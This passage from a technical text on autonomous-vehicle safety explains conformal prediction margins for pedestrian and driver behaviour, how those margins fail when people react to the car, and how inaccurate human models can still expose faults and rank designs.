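Conformal prediction doesn't require an accurate human model. It takes any program that predicts what people will do, measures how wrong the program has been, and adds a margin large enough to cover most of its errors. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use the following recipe:

1. Record K encounters that played no part in training the predictor.
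2. Score each encounter by the largest distance between where the person was and where the predictor placed them.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. To cover a share 1 − α of future encounters, use the score at position (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin.

Suppose that nine encounters with pedestrians gave errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.9 metres. For 80% coverage, the margin is the eighth smallest error (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 1.1 metres. If the car must stay 1 metre from a pedestrian, it plans to stay 2.1 metres from the predicted path. For 90% coverage, the margin is 1.9 metres. For 95%, the position is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There are only nine errors, so the margin is infinite and the engineer needs more recordings.

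If the tenth encounter is like the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest eight with probability 0.8. This proof does not depend on how people think or on the shape of the distribution. The guarantee holds even with a poor predictor, although the margin is then wide.

The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine recordings the engineer might have collected. For one set in twenty, the margin covers less than 57% of future encounters. With 1,000 recordings and a target of 90%, one set in twenty gives a margin that covers less than about 88%. The guarantee also averages over people. A margin that covers 90% of encounters overall could cover 99% for nine drivers in ten and only 9% for the tenth.

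### When people react to the margin

The recipe assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the recorded and new encounters is equally likely. Independent encounters from one unchanging population satisfy this assumption, but using the margin in a car can violate it. Engineers record pedestrians around a car that drives in one way and calculate the margin from those recordings. Once they install the margin, the car keeps a different distance, pedestrians respond to the change, and the new encounters no longer resemble the recorded ones.

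In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, with a predictor that deliberately ignores this reaction. With a margin of about 0.54, calibrated only once, coverage fell to near zero against a target of 90%. With a rule that recalibrated the margin after every change of plan, coverage also fell to near zero at first, then recovered as the plan settled. The guarantee does not hold when coverage is below the target, though a failed prediction does not necessarily mean a collision, especially when the pedestrian is moving out of the way.

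Their remedy adds an allowance for the reaction before the car uses its new plan:

new margin ≥ q + β × (change in the car's plan)

Here q is the margin calculated from encounters under the old plan, and β limits how far a person's path can shift for each unit of change in the plan. The change in the plan depends in turn on the new margin. If the plan changes by at most c for each unit of change in the margin, then κ = βc combines the two effects. When q is below the old margin r, the smallest safe choice is

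(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

Suppose the car starts with a cautious margin of 2 metres, recordings show that 0.5 would have been enough, and κ is 0.25. The next margin is (0.5 + 0.5)/1.25 = 0.8 metres. If the recordings give 0.5 again, the following margin is 0.56. In the pedestrian simulation, margins chosen this way settled at about 0.78 and kept the target coverage throughout.

The allowance is not always necessary. In a second simulation, where a drone flew among five others, none of the rules led to a collision, because all the drones had learned to avoid one another and hardly changed their behaviour when the margin changed.

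Binny and Dixit use a simpler loop without the allowance. They record encounters, recalculate the margin, let the car drive with it, and repeat until the margin stops changing. They prove that the loop converges if each change in behaviour causes a smaller change in the next round. In simulations with two or three vehicles or robots, it raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. Until the loop converges, each margin is based on people's reactions to the previous version of the car.

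*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how people would respond to each plan instead of waiting for new recordings, so its guarantee depends on a human model again. The allowance used by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also brings back this dependence, because somebody has to supply β. A fixed β also assumes that a small change in the car's plan causes only a small change in the person's path. But if the car slows slightly, a pedestrian deciding whether to cross may step into the road instead of waiting, and end up several metres from where she would otherwise have been.

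### Finding faults and comparing designs

An inaccurate human model can still expose a fault in the car, because a counterexample can be realistic even if the model's probabilities are wrong. In the pedestrian tests with Scenic described earlier, more than half of the failures found in simulation recurred on the track.

Wang and Zhou's braking formula offers another way to look for faults. They used it to simulate what a typical driver would have done in the second before each moment of assisted driving, then measured how much faster the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, relative to the gap, than it would have been with that driver. For each extra 0.01 per second, the odds that the assistance would switch off in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. This measure only slightly improved the prediction of individual takeovers. A standard score for telling takeovers from other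 moments rose from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But an engineer can use the measure to pick out recordings in which the assistance may be braking too late.

A model can also rank designs correctly even when its estimates of their absolute risks are wrong. If the error in each design's estimated risk is at most e, the model puts two designs in the right order whenever their estimates differ by more than 2e. The order can be right even for smaller differences if the same modelling error affects both estimates. For the distracted driver at the start of this section, allowing five seconds for a takeover instead of four raises the chance of success from 0.914 to 0.965 under one set of probabilities and from 0.856 to 0.928 under the other, so the engineer can prefer five seconds without knowing which set is correct.

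This reasoning fails if the design changes the driver. Suppose the car can give five seconds' notice only by calling more often, and the extra false alarms make the driver as unresponsive as the less responsive driver in the adaptation example. Her chance of taking over within five seconds is then 0.854, lower than the original driver's 0.914 within four. A model with fixed human probabilities ranks the two designs in the wrong order, and searching that model more thoroughly would not reveal the mistake.

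The case against relying on such models is strongest when someone treats the calculated probability as a measured one. A verified crash risk of 0.001 over 60 steps looks precise, but if the human model may be wrong by 0.01 in each step, the bound allows a true risk of up to 0.454, and the checker's output contains no warning of this.

Controller synthesis can make the problem worse, because it tends to select controllers whose risk the model underestimates. If a hundred controllers all have a true risk of 1%, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount of up to half a percentage point, the controller that looks safest will have an estimated risk of about 0.5%. Testing it again on the same model gives the same figure. To find the error, engineers have to test the controller with drivers whose behaviour wasn't used to build the model.
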